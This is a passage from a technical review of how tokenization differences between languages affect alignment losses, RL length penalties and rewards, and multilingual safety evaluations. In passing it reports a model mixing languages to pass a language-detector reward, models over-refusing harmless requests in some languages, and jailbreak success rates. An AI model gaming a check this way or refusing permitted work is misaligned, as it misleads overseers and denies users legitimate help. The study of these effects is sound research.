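Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, make tokenization an explicit part of the case for a new loss. They argue that DPO's reward difference will be larger for an English pair than for a similar Nepali one because the two languages have different token rates, which biases training towards languages with shorter tokenizations. They also reject SimPO's length normalization as unfair to languages that need more tokens. CAPO drops both the reference model and the divisor and adds a ratio:

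$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \big( \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \big) + \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{\log \pi(y_l \mid x)} \right).$$

The objection to SimPO is consistent with the arithmetic above, at least when the totals are equal, but the objection to DPO is not. Segmentation alone leaves DPO's sums unchanged, and the reference in this set-up was the starting model, so the reward difference was zero in every language when training began. Even if Nepali pairs had smaller differences later, DPO would give them a larger weight, because $\sigma(-m)$ rises as the margin shrinks.

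The ratio term is also flawed, because as printed it is larger when the model ranks the two answers the wrong way round. Pokharel and colleagues intend it to grow as the model becomes more confident in the preferred answer, and they illustrate it with positive rewards, such as 1.2 and 0.2. But log-probabilities are negative. If the preferred answer has a log-probability of −90 and the rejected one −110, the ratio is 0.82. If those values are swapped, it is 1.22.

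The ratio's gradient also works against the rest of the loss. At the paper's settings, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, raising the preferred answer's log-probability by one nat adds 0.1 to the bracket through the first term and subtracts 2/110, or 0.018, through the ratio. If the rejected answer has a log-probability above −20, as a short translated sentence easily could, the ratio's effect is larger and training would lower the probability of the preferred answer. The code may differ from the formula.

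The ratio also doesn't correct for token rates. It stays at 0.82 whether the extra tokens leave both sums unchanged or triple them. For two answers of similar probability, the ratio is close to 1, so it mostly adds a constant of about 2 to the bracket. That constant alone lowers the loss for an evenly matched pair from 0.69 to 0.13, which probably explains much of why CAPO's training loss was lower than DPO's from the start.

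The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 800 training pairs, 100 for translation from English into each of Arabic, Dutch, German, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian, Vietnamese and Chinese. The preferred answer was a machine translation that a person had corrected, and the rejected answer was the uncorrected version. In one of the two examples in the paper, the preferred and rejected German sentences are identical. Nepali, the language used in the illustration, is in neither the training data nor the benchmarks.

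The baselines were the untrained model, DPO, SimPO, and DPO with an extra term that raises the preferred answer's probability. The table gives scores out of 10 on a multilingual version of MT-Bench, with 80 conversations per language and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. French, Spanish and Japanese were not in the training data.

| Language | Untrained | DPO | SimPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.83 | 8.12 | 6.49 | 8.08 |
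| German | 7.43 | 7.01 | 7.25 | 7.07 |
| Italian | 6.80 | 7.16 | 6.87 | 7.39 |
| Chinese | 6.55 | 6.60 | 6.87 | 7.62 |
| French | 7.01 | 6.93 | 6.72 | 7.40 |
| Spanish | 6.73 | 7.07 | 7.72 | 7.09 |
| Japanese | 6.85 | 6.71 | 6.75 | 7.18 |
| Average | 7.03 | 7.09 | 6.95 | 7.40 |

CAPO has the best average, but SimPO's scores don't follow the pattern expected from its divisor. SimPO lost most in English, the language with the fewest tokens, and gained almost a point in Spanish. CAPO's other benchmark results were mostly modest gains over DPO. It won the news summary comparison in six of eight languages, losing in English and Vietnamese, and scored one to six percentage points higher on seven of eight instruction-following measures.

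Pokharel and colleagues put more weight on reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. CAPO beat DPO by 16 per cent on average and came first in every language except English. But they computed the scores from the trained model's log-probabilities alone, while DPO trains the model to improve its scores relative to a reference model. In their German example, the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores is −3.72 for the untrained model, −0.26 after DPO and 5.75 after CAPO. DPO improved on its reference, but the pair still counts as wrong because the gap is negative.

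The study used a single tokenizer and reports no token counts, so it can't show that token rates caused any of these differences. One of its analyses suggests a different explanation, since the shift in reward difference from DPO to CAPO tended to be larger in languages where the corrected and uncorrected translations were less alike (the correlation between similarity and shift was −0.47).

### MPO and the gap per token

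A second multilingual method keeps the divisor and builds its target on it. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start from the gap between a safe and an unsafe answer in language $t$:

$$\mathrm{RG}^t = \frac{1}{T_w} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{T_l} \log \pi(y_l \mid x).$$

They measured this gap on 100 safety prompts they translated from English and compared it with the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse properly. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they also computed a DPO-style summed gap, using the base model as the reference.

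| | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap per token | 1.58 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Summed gap | 27.0 | 25.1 | 22.8 | 27.9 | 32.2 | 29.8 |
| Attack success (%) | 9 | 22 | 50 | 15 | 55 | 57 |

The per-token gap tracks safety fairly well, but the summed gap is largest in Bengali and Swahili, where the model is least safe. Zhao and colleagues attribute the summed gap's failure partly to length, since harmful answers are usually longer than refusals, and partly to the base model being the wrong reference. They changed both at once, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more.

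Token premiums must account for some of the differences in per-token gap between languages, but probably not most. On Qwen2.5, the gap is 1.87 in English and 0.14 in Bengali, a factor of about 13. Bengali's premium on that tokenizer is about 4.5, so even if the premium reduces the per-token gap by that full factor, a factor of about 3 remains unexplained.

MPO trains the other languages to match the English gap. Its main term is the squared difference

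$$\big( \beta\, \mathrm{RG}^t - \mathrm{RG}^{\mathrm{en}} \big)^2,$$

where a frozen copy of the model supplies the English gap, and $\beta$ is 1 for Llama. A second term holds the model's internal representations of English prompts in place.

Two languages can have the same average gap per token but different total gaps in log-probability. In the pair with −90 and −110, the English gap is 0.2 nats per token. If the 300-token translation has the same two log-probabilities, its gap is 0.067 nats per token, and MPO penalises it for falling short of English, although the safe answer leads by 20 nats in both languages. Training would continue until the translation's total gap reached 60 nats. SimPO's divisor also weakens each update for a high-premium language, but MPO sets an explicit target that requires a total gap $P$ times the English one. For a language with a premium below 1, the squared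 term could reduce a total gap that was already as large as the English one.

These languages may need a stricter target. Zhao and colleagues also trained Llama towards fixed gaps and tested it on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts translated by native speakers. With a target of 1.58, the English average, attacks succeeded 6 per cent of the time in Bengali and 14 per cent in Swahili. Dividing 1.58 by a premium of 3 gives 0.53, and at a similar target of 0.5 the rates were 22 and 45 per cent. Correcting the target for token counts would therefore probably have made the model less safe. Raising the target to 2.0 reduced the average attack success rate to 2 per cent, but it also lowered the average MT-Bench score from 5.17 to 4.47, with the largest loss in Arabic.

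Removing length normalization from MPO raised average attack success on MultiJail from 6 to 45 per cent, above the 32 per cent before any training. This increase may reflect unstable training as much as length bias, because a summed gap is far larger than an average one and squaring magnifies the difference. The result may therefore be weaker evidence for dividing by length than it first appears.

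The baselines in the same study come closest to directly testing how SimPO's divisor affects safety. Every method used the same 700 training pairs, 100 in each of seven languages. The table shows the percentage of MultiJail attacks that succeeded against Llama.

| | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.6 | 20.3 | 16.8 | 52.4 | 37.8 | 49.5 |
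| DPO | 6.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 15.9 | 37.1 | 22.9 |
| SimPO | 9.2 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 30.5 | 42.2 | 40.6 |
| MPO | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 10.8 | 12.4 |

If the divisor weakens training in high-premium languages, SimPO should fall furthest behind DPO there. In English, Chinese, Arabic and Korean, SimPO achieved 60 to 70 per cent of DPO's reduction. In Bengali, probably the language the tokenizer splits most finely of the six, it achieved a third of DPO's reduction. Swahili can't be compared this way because DPO barely changed the result there.

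The pattern does not hold in the study's other results. On AdvBench-X, another set of translated harmful prompts, SimPO again achieved about a third of DPO's reduction in Bengali, but only 17 per cent of it in Arabic and 11 per cent in Korean. With Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, neither method changed the Bengali result on MultiJail by more than four points. SimPO also differs from DPO in having a target margin and no reference model, and either difference could affect languages unequally.

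## Length limits and rewards assigned to tokens

A token premium can also change the reward, before the software computes any loss. Many training recipes penalize long answers or cut them off at a fixed length, and some assign rewards to individual tokens.

### The soft penalty for long answers

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens per answer, so developers set a maximum. *DAPO* adds a penalty to the reward that grows over a zone just below that maximum:

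$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0, & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1, & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens. The maximum $L_{\max}$ is 20,480 tokens and the zone $L_{\text{cache}}$ is 4,096 tokens wide, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens.

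An English solution of 7,000 tokens incurs no penalty. In a language with a premium of 2.5, the same solution takes 17,500 tokens, which is 1,116 tokens into the penalty zone, so it loses 1,116/4,096, or 0.27. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so the loss is about 14 per cent of the difference between the two scores. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, uses the same formula but divides the penalty by ten. With the same limits, the solution would lose 0.027, while a correct answer adds 0.9.

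If every answer in a group loses 0.27, subtracting the group's average cancels the loss. The penalty matters when the answers differ in length. Suppose a second correct solution takes 6,000 tokens in English and 15,000 in the other language. The two English solutions earn the same reward, but the shorter translation earns 0.27 more than the longer one. The longer translation still scores 0.73, far above a wrong answer, so the soft penalty mainly pushes the model to write less in that language.

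### Answers that are cut off

Hard truncation lowers the score more. A solution that takes 9,000 tokens in English takes 22,500 in a language with a tokenizer premium of 2.5, so generation stops at 20,480, before the final answer. The same reasoning scores 1 in English but −2 in translation, which gets −1 for having no correct answer and another −1 for its length.

*DAPO* warns that punishing truncated answers adds noise, because sound reasoning can lose reward just for being long. Excluding truncated answers from the loss raised accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30 to 36 per cent, and adding the soft penalty later raised it from 38 to 41. In a multilingual run, excluding truncated answers would remove a false signal, but it would also remove more training examples from high-premium languages, especially on problems that need long solutions.

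*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied the simplest rule, which gives zero reward to any answer over the limit. The researchers sampled 16 answers per problem from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The variance of the advantages rose from 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens to 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. Early in training, nearly half the problems had zero reward on all 16 answers, mostly because of truncation. Those problems provide no training signal for GRPO, since every advantage is zero.

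In a language with a premium of 2, a limit of 8,000 tokens holds as much content as 4,000 would in English, so more groups of answers would probably fail completely. One remedy in *DLER* is to replace prompts whose answers all fail or all succeed. In a batch that mixes languages, this could replace prompts in high-premium languages with English ones without anyone noticing.

### How an output cap changes the measured gap

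Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Mind the Cap*, measured the effect of a token cap in evaluation, without any training. They gave 250 grade-school mathematics problems in German, Thai and Swahili to Qwen3-8B, with eight samples per problem. The model either reasoned in the language of the problem or first translated the problem into English and solved it in English. They generated up to 4,096 tokens and scored each answer as if it had stopped at various smaller caps. The table shows accuracy with translation minus accuracy without it, in percentage points.

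| Output cap in tokens | German | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −1.4 | 0.8 | −8.1 |
| 256 | 10.3 | 41.6 | 5.0 |
| 512 | 11.0 | 48.4 | 22.8 |
| 1,024 | 9.4 | 40.8 | 23.4 |
| 4,096 | 9.4 | 40.6 | 23.3 |

With a 128-token cap, translating first looks worse in German and Swahili because the model often reaches the cap before it finishes the translation.

Goyal and Ray then multiplied the cap for native reasoning by each language's premium, which was 1.56 for German, 2.55 for Thai and 1.94 for Swahili. The largest gains in accuracy were 34.2 points in German at a cap of 192, 38.9 in Thai at 256 and 15.0 in Swahili at 128. At 1,024, no language gained more than 0.15 points. New generations, each stopped at its own cap, gave similar peak gains of 34.7, 38.6 and 13.7 points. The extra tokens help only if some correct answers finish between the original cap and the enlarged one. The 41-point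 gap in Thai at 4,096 tokens must have other causes, such as the model's comprehension of the question.

They also added about 6,700 entries learned from Thai reasoning to the tokenizer, which lowered Thai's premium from 2.55 to 2.21. When they retokenized the existing answers and applied the same caps, the gap narrowed by 4.9 points at 512 tokens and not at all at 1,024. Reusing the answers isolates the effect of token counts on truncation, but a model retrained with the new tokenizer might write different answers.

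A stated limit can affect accuracy even when it isn't enforced. With the real cap fixed at 2,048 tokens, telling the model it had 128 tokens instead of 2,048 raised Thai accuracy from 58.1 to 63.2 per cent but had no clear effect in German.

### Counting a budget in words

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, argue for measuring reasoning in words. They found that Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English on the tokenizers of three model families. A uniform token cap is therefore about 2.4 times tighter in Greek.

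Researchers fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA on 118,092 examples, mostly in Greek, half of them with written-out reasoning. On 5,156 Greek test questions, the share of reasoning traces in Greek rose from zero to about 98 per cent. The change in trace length looks different in words than in tokens. After training, NVIDIA's Nemotron used fewer words by a factor of 1.5, but its median trace only fell from 681 to 638 tokens. Alibaba's Qwen used fewer words by a factor of 3.7 and fewer tokens by a factor of about three (586 instead of 1,788). OpenAI's gpt-oss used slightly more words, and its median trace rose from 396 to 640 tokens.

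These figures also suggest that 2.4 is too high for actual reasoning. Dividing the reduction in words by the reduction in tokens shows that Qwen used only about 1.2 times as many tokens per word after training, and Nemotron about 1.4 times as many. The original traces already mixed some Greek into their English, and numbers and formulas probably take about as many tokens in either language. A word budget also has the same problem as fertility, because a word does not carry the same amount of content in every language.

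In the same study's trial of GRPO on paired Greek and English prompts, a cap of 1,024 tokens truncated about 90 per cent of answers. Truncated answers received no reward for correctness, so the model learned only to finish and to use the right format. Kirouane and Petrocheilos raised the cap to 1,536 tokens. After that run, the share of Greek answers without the requested final line fell from 24.1 to 2.5 per cent. After a control run with random rewards, it was 22.1 per cent. The study does not give truncation rates by language.

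### Longer reasoning or finer segmentation?

A model may write more tokens in Thai than in another language because the tokenizer splits Thai more finely or because the model reasons at greater length. If the question is the same in both languages, the ratio of input tokens estimates the effect of segmentation. Dividing the ratio of output tokens by the ratio of input tokens gives a rough measure of how much content the model wrote in Thai relative to the other language, provided it reasoned in the language of the question.

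*mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) provides such counts for 25 questions from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, in official translations into 43 languages. With Anthropic's Claude models, Thai took 2.71 times as many input tokens as English and 2.01 times as many output tokens. The table also includes Goyal and Ray's ratios for Qwen3-8B. Their input figure is the token premium, and their output figure compares median reasoning lengths.

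| Language and model | Input ratio | Output ratio | Output ÷ input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai, Claude | 2.71 | 2.01 | 0.74 |
| Thai, Qwen3-8B | 2.55 | 2.04 | 0.80 |
| German, Qwen3-8B | 1.56 | 1.47 | 0.94 |
| Swahili, Qwen3-8B | 1.94 | 1.18 | 0.61 |

In all four cases, segmentation more than accounts for the extra tokens. The models seem to have written less content than in English, so a cap scaled by the full premium would allow more tokens than they typically use. Typical length is not enough to judge a cap by, though, because about a tenth of Qwen's Swahili answers ran to the 4,096-token limit.

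The Claude figure is less certain because Sapenov and Savelka did not control which language Claude reasoned in. It sometimes reasoned in English about Icelandic questions, and it reasoned partly in Russian about Kazakh ones. The Qwen traces have less of this problem, since an automatic classifier placed 92 to 99 per cent of them in the intended language.

Across the 43 languages, the correlation between input and output tokens was 0.95 for Claude but only 0.33 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's input ratio was highest in Greek (1.84), while its output ratio was highest in Icelandic (1.51). How the question is split into tokens therefore explains little of the variation in GPT-5.1's output, perhaps because much of its hidden reasoning is in English.

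### Rewards at every token

Some methods reward each token instead of the whole answer. Suppose a scorer gives 0.005 for every token written in a suitable tone. A 100-token English answer earns 0.5, and its 300-token translation earns 1.5. If a correct answer is worth 1, tone counts for half as much as correctness in English and one and a half times as much in the translation. Averaging the token rewards instead of summing them gives 0.005 in both languages.

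However, a summed reward does not always grow with the premium, as the KL penalty shows. The total also stays the same if each token's reward is the change it makes to a running score, because those changes add up to the final score minus the starting score.

Averaging penalties over tokens can also treat languages unequally. Suppose a scorer gives −1 to a harmful word, but only at the token that completes it. If the same response takes 100 tokens in one language and 300 in another, the sum is −1 in both, but the average is −0.01 in the first and −0.0033 in the second. Averaging is therefore too lenient on the language with more tokens when the scorer penalizes the word once, though it is fair when the scorer penalizes every token of the word.

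### Carrying a final reward back

When the only reward comes at the end, PPO uses the critic's estimate $V(s_t)$ of the reward still to come to work out how much each earlier token contributed. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, give the usual formula for the advantage of token $t$:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

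Each $\delta$ measures the critic's prediction error at one token. The trace-decay parameter $\lambda$, typically 0.95, reduces the weight of later errors. An error 100 tokens later has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, and one 300 tokens later has a weight of about 0.0000002. Only the last 14 tokens receive at least half of the final error. They make up 14 per cent of a 100-token answer but less than 5 per cent of its 300-token translation.

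An accurate critic offsets this. Suppose an early mistake lowers the chance of a correct answer from 0.8 to 0.3. An accurate critic lowers its estimate immediately, so the token responsible gets a $\delta$ of −0.5 at full weight, however many tokens follow. If the critic's estimate drops only at the end, that token receives almost none of the −0.5. The premium therefore matters most in languages where the critic is inaccurate, which may well be those with little training data.

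The critic also learns from the final reward, and training it with $\lambda = 0.95$ weakens that signal in the same way. Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic, kept 0.95 for the policy, and trained the critic before reinforcement learning began. In their experiments, which did not compare languages, PPO's score on competition mathematics rose from 5.6 to 49.0.

*VAPO* (2025), from the same company, ByteDance, adjusts the policy's parameter to the length $l$ of each answer:

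$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, this gives a $\lambda$ of 0.95 for 100 tokens and 0.983 for 300, and the final surprise has a weight of about 0.006 at the start of the answer in both cases. So a rule intended for long reasoning also removes most of the premium's effect. *VAPO* argues that a fixed $\lambda$ is a problem even with a perfect critic. That is plausible for noise but not for bias, because a perfect critic has no errors to accumulate. GRPO avoids the decay because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

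### Rewards for using the right language

Reinforcement learning can make a model switch to English, so some developers reward it for staying in the user's language. If the reward depends on the share of tokens in that language, the premium distorts it. Suppose a share $s$ of an answer's content is in the target language and the rest is in English. The target language's share of the tokens is

$$\frac{sP}{sP + 1 - s}.$$

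At a premium of 3, an answer whose content is half English has 75 per cent of its tokens in the target language. A requirement that 90 per cent of tokens be in the target language is met when only 75 per cent of the content is, so the reward allows more English in the languages that the tokenizer splits most finely.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) instead measures the share of words in a given language, after removing formulas. It reports on three small models trained with GRPO on grade-school mathematics translated into five languages. When only correctness earned a reward, the share of Ukrainian words in Llama-3.2-3B's answers to Ukrainian problems fell from about 83 to 0.3 per cent, while accuracy rose by 17 points to 70.9 per cent. A language-consistency reward almost completely prevented the switch but reduced the gain in accuracy.

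Token costs probably did not cause that switch. Qwen2.5-1.5B still wrote 99.3 per cent of its words in Ukrainian under the same training, although a closely related Qwen tokenizer split Ukrainian into more tokens than Llama's did in Ovcharov's example. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* attributes the drift to English reasoning, which more often led to correct answers and so earned more reward.

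A length limit could add to this pressure. By switching to English, the model could shorten the 17,500-token solution to 7,000 tokens and recover the 0.27 it lost. *Magistral* gives a reward of 0.1 for language consistency and caps the soft length penalty at 0.1, so a model that switches loses at least as much in language reward as it saves in length penalty. Under *DAPO*'s larger penalty, a language reward of 0.1 would be too small to prevent switching.

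Magistral's reward uses a classifier to check whether the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language, so it does not depend on token counts. *Think Natively* (2025) likewise subtracts a full point unless a detector finds only the input language. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) checks the characters' script, which would not distinguish Swahili from English.

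Coarse checks are easier to game. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained with the *Think Natively* method often mixed Chinese and English words into its reasoning but used enough of the target language to pass the detector.

These rewards seem to reduce performance only modestly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test in which a language reward kept a 7-billion-parameter model's language consistent, with similar results in mathematics and slightly worse ones in coding. The rewards may be unnecessary if earlier training has firmly established the language. In the Greek study, 98.2 per cent of reasoning was still in Greek after reinforcement learning without a language reward.

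### Extra weight on argument tokens

In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) studied models that call software tools and sometimes choose the right tool but fill in its arguments in the wrong language, such as "tomorrow" for a user who wrote "mañana". They trained Qwen2.5-14B on Spanish requests and, in some runs, tripled the reward on tokens inside argument values. The table shows the percentage of calls with arguments in the right language, then the percentage that were correct overall.

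| Method | Normal weight | Triple weight |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.0, 55.3 | 77.7, 55.9 |
| PPO | 71.1, 45.4 | 50.8, 25.9 |

Chauhan and colleagues attribute PPO's collapse to normalizing advantages across the whole batch instead of within a group, but they did not test this by changing the normalization alone. GRPO's gain is also small compared with the variation elsewhere in the paper. In another comparison, GRPO without a stated token weight reached 81.2 per cent for language. Supervised fine-tuning without any token weighting reached 79.1 per cent for language and 67.4 per cent for complete calls.

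A fixed weight on argument values gives them a larger share of the total in a high-premium language. Suppose a call has 40 tokens of function names and punctuation and 20 tokens of English argument values. Tripling the weight of the values gives them 60 per cent of the total. In a language with a premium of 3, the same values take 60 tokens and get 82 per cent, which leaves much less weight for choosing the right function. Spanish has a low premium, so a weight that worked in this experiment could be too large for Khmer or Odia.

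## How safety behaviour differs between languages

If token counts distort alignment training, models may end up less safe in some languages than in others. Yong and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4's safeguards were weaker in low-resource languages (those with little digital text), such as Zulu. More recent evaluations cover more languages and models, and show gaps that vary a good deal by model and type of request.

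### Two open models in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, by AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union. The test covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The paper labels the models A and B in its results without identifying which is which.

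Of the 699 prompts in the full set, 251 tested resistance to jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards or earlier instructions). The others concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Human annotators marked a response as acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm, so a model could pass by refusing or by answering safely.

On average, 85.1 per cent of model A's responses were acceptable and 73.7 per cent of model B's. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. The type of request made a larger difference than the language. Both models were weakest on jailbreaking, where at least one of them scored around 50 per cent in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. They did best on intellectual property in most languages. On privacy, both models scored lower in English than in other languages,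 and the gap between English and the best language was about 8 per cent for model A and 14 per cent for model B.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, cites this test as evidence that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in lower-resource languages. The test offers weaker support for the point about lower-resource languages, since Japanese and Korean have plenty of text online and were among the weakest on jailbreaking. Swahili results also depended heavily on the model, differing by up to 31 percentage points between the two models.

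The Cantonese test was smaller, with 148 prompts and no jailbreaking, so its overall score is not comparable with the others. The Canadian team that annotated it found acceptable English responses paired with unacceptable Cantonese ones as often as the reverse. The models often answered the same prompt differently in the two languages, but neither language was safer overall.

Vij and colleagues based their results on a single run per language and had few annotators for most of them. Repeat runs in English and Japanese were consistent enough to suggest that the main pattern is not due to chance.

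### When a harmless output is a misunderstanding

One Telugu prompt in the joint test asked whether a man in Yokohama was a certain person's biological parent. The model produced incoherent text about a film star and a village in the United States, and switched to English partway through. The reply was neither a refusal nor a safe answer, though it contained no usable private information. Annotators saw more such output in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili than in the other languages.

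Nonsense replies can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in each of two languages. In the first language it refuses 75, answers 15 safely and gives harmful help with 10. In the second it refuses 45, answers 5 safely, gives harmful help with 10 and responds to the other 40 with nonsense. The rate of harmful output is 10 per cent in both languages, but in the second language 10 of the 60 coherent replies are harmful, or 17 per cent. A model that understood all 100 requests could therefore do more harm in that language. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for African languages, also warns that low rates of harmful output can reflect a failure to understand the prompt.

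A high refusal rate can be misleading too. A model that declined every request in Punjabi would never give harmful help in that language, but it would be useless. Evaluators therefore include harmless requests and measure over-refusal, the share of these requests that the model declines.

### Twelve South Asian languages

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) try to separate these outcomes. Their 500 English prompts cover subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, and a quarter are harmless controls. Native speakers translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Odia, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Gujarati, Punjabi, Nepali and Urdu. Ten models answered all 6,000 translations, and GPT-4o labelled each response.

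Overall, it labelled 50.5 per cent of responses safe, 18.7 per cent unsafe, 18.4 per cent refusals and 12.4 per cent ambiguous. The table shows the percentages for eight of the models. The last column gives the standard deviation of the safe rate across the twelve languages, in percentage points.

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous | Spread between languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
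| Grok-3 | 83.7 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Llama 4 | 78.7 | 5.3 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 2.6 | 27.1 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Command A | 59.2 | 12.9 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 58.5 | 20.7 | 16.1 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Command R | 33.8 | 33.5 | 11.2 | 21.5 | 13.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.9 | 45.5 | 35.3 | 6.4 | 11.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 4.6 | 49.5 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 4.0 |

Safe rates varied far more between models than between languages. The best and worst models differed by 79 points, while the spread between languages was at most 14 points. Across models, Hindi and Marathi had relatively high safe rates, and Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and ambiguous responses.

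The labels reflect factual accuracy as well as safety, because the judge's instructions define a factually incorrect answer as unsafe. A model that knows little Odia can therefore score badly without helping anyone do harm. This probably explains much of Qwen1.5's result. Even if all of its safe responses had been to harmless controls, more than 80 per cent of those controls would have received a label other than safe. The safe category also overlaps with refusals, because the instructions allow an "appropriate refusal" to count as safe. In the published Kannada examples, a reply that condemned arson was labelled safe, while one that declined to teach shoplifting was labelled a refusal.

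For a given model and prompt, the responses to all twelve translations received the same label only 12.8 per cent of the time. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri treat this as evidence of severe drift between languages, but full agreement is a demanding standard. If each translation independently had an 84 per cent chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all twelve would get it only about 12 per cent of the time. A refusal in Tamil and a safe explanation in Hindi also count as a disagreement, although neither is harmful. Agreement between models was even rarer, with all ten getting the same label on just 0.35 per cent of prompts in a given language.

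Over-refusal did not consistently follow the amount of text available in a language. Mistral 7B refused 61.6 per cent of harmless prompts in Punjabi and 24.0 per cent in Odia. But Qwen1.5's highest rate was in Hindi, at 33.6 per cent, and Llama 4 refused 23.2 per cent in Telugu. The overall rate across models and languages was much lower, between 4 and 9 per cent.

The study also capped every response at 200 tokens. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, where Odia has a premium of 5.01, 200 tokens of Odia hold about as much as 40 tokens of English. A response that stops mid-explanation can easily look ambiguous, and the judge labelled one Kannada response ambiguous because it was incomplete. Odia had the highest ambiguity rates, including 53.8 per cent for Qwen1.5 and 38.2 per cent for Command A. The cap may account for some of this ambiguity. If so, token counts affected the measurement, apart from any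 effect they had on training. The study does not report how many responses reached the cap.

An appendix examines tokenization using the tokenizers of IndicBERT and XLM-R, two multilingual models that are not among the ten tested. On a sample of 5,000 prompts, neither tokenizer produced any "unknown" tokens, and they averaged 1.33 and 1.47 tokens per word. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that unknown tokens are unlikely to explain the differences in safety. That is plausible, but a tokenizer that falls back on bytes can split Odia into many pieces without producing unknown tokens. The appendix therefore does not show how finely the tested models split these languages.

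### Developers' tests of frontier models

Results for newer commercial models are much better, though they cover fewer languages. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports test results for single requests by language. The table compares that model with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same prompts. For each model, it shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful response, then the percentage of harmless requests it refused.

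| Language | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.40, 0.04 | 0.89, 0.37 |
| Arabic | 1.81, 0.07 | 0.13, 1.09 |
| Mandarin | 2.66, 0.14 | 0.36, 0.56 |
| French | 1.54, 0.09 | 0.28, 0.54 |
| Korean | 2.91, 0.08 | 0.28, 0.82 |
| Russian | 1.96, 0.06 | 0.39, 0.35 |
| Hindi | 2.08, 0.13 | 0.22, 1.06 |

Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful responses about twice as often in Korean as in English. Opus 4.6 gave them most often in English, at nearly seven times its rate in Arabic. Opus 4.5, released between the two, also did worst in English.

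Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests almost three times as often in Arabic and Hindi as in English. Together with the low rates of harmful responses, this suggests that the model was more cautious in those languages rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic also suggests that the balance of caution differs slightly between languages. All these rates are small, and the system card gives no error bars for individual languages.

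Later cards pool the languages, which hides most differences between them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that 94.67 per cent of responses to harmful requests were harmless when the model ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds). The test used the same seven languages. If each had the same number of prompts, the model could have failed on 20 per cent of requests in one language and 2.9 per cent in each of the others and had the same average. A pooled result shows the rate for each language only when it is 0 or 100 per cent. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in that setting, so its over-refusal rate did not differ between languages on this test. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 reports harmless responses to all single harmful requests about child safety in every tested language.

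Other developers' figures can be even less informative. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* summarizes multilingual safety in a single figure, a change of about 0.1 per cent from the previous model. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences across the usual seven languages.

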